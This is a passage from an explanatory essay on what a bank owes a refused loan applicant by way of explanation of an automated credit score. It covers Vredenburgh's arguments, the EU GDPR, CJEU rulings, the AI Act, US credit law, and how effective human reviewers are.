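Suppose for now that the bank's score is simple enough to write down. It starts at 500 and adds a point for each month at the applicant's current address, up to 60. It subtracts 40 for each missed payment in the past two years and 15 for each application for credit elsewhere in the past six months. The bank lends to anyone with at least 490. Nadia has been at her address for 20 months, has one recent missed payment on record and has just applied to two other lenders, so she scores 500 + 20 − 40 − 30 = 450.

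The bank could tell her the *rule*. She could then work out that if she waits ten months without applying elsewhere, she will reach 490, even with the missed payment still on record.

It could tell her the *factors that decided her case*, which were mainly the missed payment and the two applications. If the missed payment was another customer's, she would know what to dispute.

The bank could tell her *what would have changed the result*. Without the missed payment, she would have scored 490 and got the loan. The two applications lowered her score by 30 points, but the bank would still have refused her without them because she would have scored only 480.

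Or it could offer a *human review*, in which an employee looks at her application again.

| What Nadia gets | What she can do with it | Does the bank need causal understanding of the score? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Object to it, or plan to meet it | Yes, of how the score generally turns data into a result |
| The deciding factors | Check them for mistakes | Yes, of what produced her result |
| What would have changed the result | Correct or change that item | Only of how the result responds to different data, which the bank can find by rerunning the score |
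| A human review | Add facts that the score lacked | No, if the reviewer judges the application afresh |

If the score is too complex to write down, the bank can build a simpler model and test how often it agrees with the score on new applicants. Vredenburgh thinks such a high-level description of the rule is usually enough if the bank also gives its reasons for the rule. She adds that people need to know what generally helps borrowers repay. That requires causal knowledge of borrowers, which the bank won't get by studying the score.

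Her best example of a case where knowing the rule is enough is an Australian government program that looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread each person's annual income evenly across the year, so it wrongly demanded money from seasonal workers who had earned a lot in some months and nothing in others. Once people knew the method, they could correct these mistakes without learning how the program had handled their own case. But they already knew what they had earned and when. Nadia could read the bank's whole rule and still not find out that the bank had counted someone else's missed payment as hers.

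### Reasons that people can game, or that mislead them

A bank may fear that applicants will use an explanation to raise their scores without becoming better borrowers. For example, an applicant named Nadia gains 30 points if she stops applying to other lenders, although this makes her no more able to repay. If many people did the same, the score would predict repayment less accurately, and the bank might charge other borrowers more to cover its losses.

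Vredenburgh answers that explanations should tell people what causes good outcomes, so that they work on those causes. But if the score instead rewards something that merely tends to accompany them, such as a long stay at one address, Nadia could follow the advice, become a reliable borrower and still be refused. Telling her the rule as well would prevent this, but would also show her how to game it. The risk of gaming is therefore a reason to withhold some parts of some rules, but not to hide a recorded missed payment, since Nadia gains from knowing about it only if the record is wrong or she starts paying on time.

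Explanations can also mislead people. In the diet-app experiment, empty explanations gave people as strong a feeling of understanding as real ones did. A bank could mislead Nadia by telling her, truthfully, that she would have got the loan if she had lived at her address for 60 months, without mentioning the missed payment.

To guard against this, Vredenburgh proposes giving people free access to experts who help them understand and challenge decisions. An adviser who hears from fifty refused applicants may notice a pattern that none of them could see alone. If the stakes are high and people still have no chance to understand how to meet the criteria, she would forbid an opaque system that imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to. She allows vaguer explanations for systems that distribute other benefits.

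Forbidding the opaque system could leave other applicants without loans. Suppose that among 1,000 people who would repay, a lender wrongly refuses 50 using the opaque score and 80 using a readable one, and that it accepts the same number of people who would default either way. With the readable score, it wrongly refuses 30 more people. If the reasons help at least 30 of the 80 get their refusals overturned, and nobody could do so under the opaque score, no more people who would repay go without a loan than before. If fewer than 30 succeed, some applicants go without a loan so that others can have reasons.

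In such cases, Vredenburgh asks whether each person could reasonably reject the arrangement, rather than deciding by counting. Someone wrongly refused a loan by the opaque score can't find out why. The readable score at least lets the people it wrongly refuses argue their case, though they might reply that they would rather have had the loan.

The bank could avoid this drawback by deciding with the complex score and explaining with the simple model, an approach Vredenburgh generally accepts. But the less closely the two agree, the more misleading the explanation becomes. The bank should at least check that the simple model would also lead it to refuse Nadia before using that model to explain its decision.

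### What the law gives the applicant

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. She can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

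According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling that credit scoring itself counts as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the result. Having an employee sign off every score may therefore not exempt a bank from these duties, despite the word "solely".

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, contradicting the assessment the operator had acted on. An Austrian court found the explanation insufficient in 2019, but CK had to go back to court to enforce that decision.

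The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't satisfy the duty by handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from this duty. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Nadia would then learn that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, but the bank would also have to avoid misleading her by choosing her address as the explanation.

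If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A country can't have a general rule that denies access to trade secrets, as Austria had. An expert in the case wanted CK to receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a list of scores covering a year, so that she could check the explanation herself, but the CJEU did not adopt this list. A person may therefore get an explanation she understands but has to rely on a regulator or a court to verify it.

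Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on such a system has the right to an explanation from the organisation that used it. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for such organisations, the explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

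In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed part of the AI Act. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. A new EU directive on consumer credit will give applicants a right to human intervention whenever a check of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, according to a European Parliament summary. Unlike the GDPR, this right doesn't require the decision to be *solely* automated. Member states must apply the directive from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023).

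| Provision | What it offers Nadia | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, right of access | An explanation of how the bank used her data | Applies |
| GDPR, automated decisions | Human intervention and a chance to contest | Applies |
| Consumer credit directive | Human intervention | Applies from 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the decision's main elements | In application since 2 August 2026, but its effect is unclear |
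| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can oversee | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

The effect of Article 86 is unclear because it covers only high-risk systems. The Omnibus did not change the article but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Nadia may not be able to rely on it before December 2027. Even then, if a private bank already uses the score, the Act will cover it only if its design changes significantly after that date. For now, her best claim is under the GDPR. That could also change. Freshfields, another law firm, reports that the EU is still negotiating a separate package on data and cybersecurity and may agree on it in the first half of 2027.

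According to Vredenburgh, US credit law instead requires a lender to give the consumer the "principal reasons" for any adverse decision. Nadia's letter might list the missed payment and the two recent applications. She would learn which records to check, but might wrongly conclude that she would have got the loan if she had not applied elsewhere.

US discrimination law starts from the pattern of decisions across groups rather than from a single refusal. Under a rule of thumb from the US agency that enforces it, if an employer hires half the applicants from one group and 40 per cent or fewer from another, that counts as evidence of discrimination, and the employer must justify its procedure. A bank's lending could show a similar unfair pattern even if every refused applicant received a true and sensible explanation.

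### Can the human reviewer do the job?

The European rules rely on people to correct a system's mistakes. Suppose 100 refused applicants ask for a review, and ten of them would have repaid. A reviewer who overturns ten refusals at random will, on average, approve one applicant who repays and nine who default. Although she has overturned the right number of refusals, she has left the bank worse off and hardly helped the applicants.

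Reviewers may not do much better by looking at the score again, since people in the hotel-review experiment could barely tell a program's good advice from its bad. Bank staff know more about lending than those participants knew about fake reviews, but while they find out when someone they accepted defaults, they don't find out whether someone they refused would have repaid. The reviewer therefore has little chance of learning where the score wrongly refuses people, which is what Nadia needs her to know.

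Nadia can help by bringing new information. If she shows that the missed payment was another customer's, the reviewer can correct the record and recalculate the score without understanding how the scoring works. But she has to know that the payment mattered before she can think of disputing it. The CJEU likewise treats the right to an explanation mainly as a way for people to give their view and contest the decision.

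Experience outside the laboratory suggests the same, though it comes from single cases. When Indiana tried automating its welfare applications, people received refusals for "failure to cooperate" and didn't know what the phrase meant. In a 2018 book by Virginia Eubanks, which Vredenburgh quotes, a state senator recalled that applicants used to call a caseworker, who could tell them which document or signature was missing. The caseworkers were useful because they knew the procedure and could talk to the applicant, which is a different skill from spotting errors in a score.

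CK's case is less encouraging about official review. The Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the court's 2019 decision against Dun & Bradstreet concluded that the company had explained enough, although it had told CK nothing more since that decision. The court that heard her next challenge saw clear signs that the company's information did not match the facts.

Neither case shows how often bank reviewers catch wrongful refusals. A bank could measure this by making small loans to a random sample of applicants whose refusals its reviewers had upheld, and comparing their repayment rate with that of applicants who received similar loans after reviewers overturned their refusals. If the two rates were equal, the reviewers would not be distinguishing applicants who repay from those who don't.
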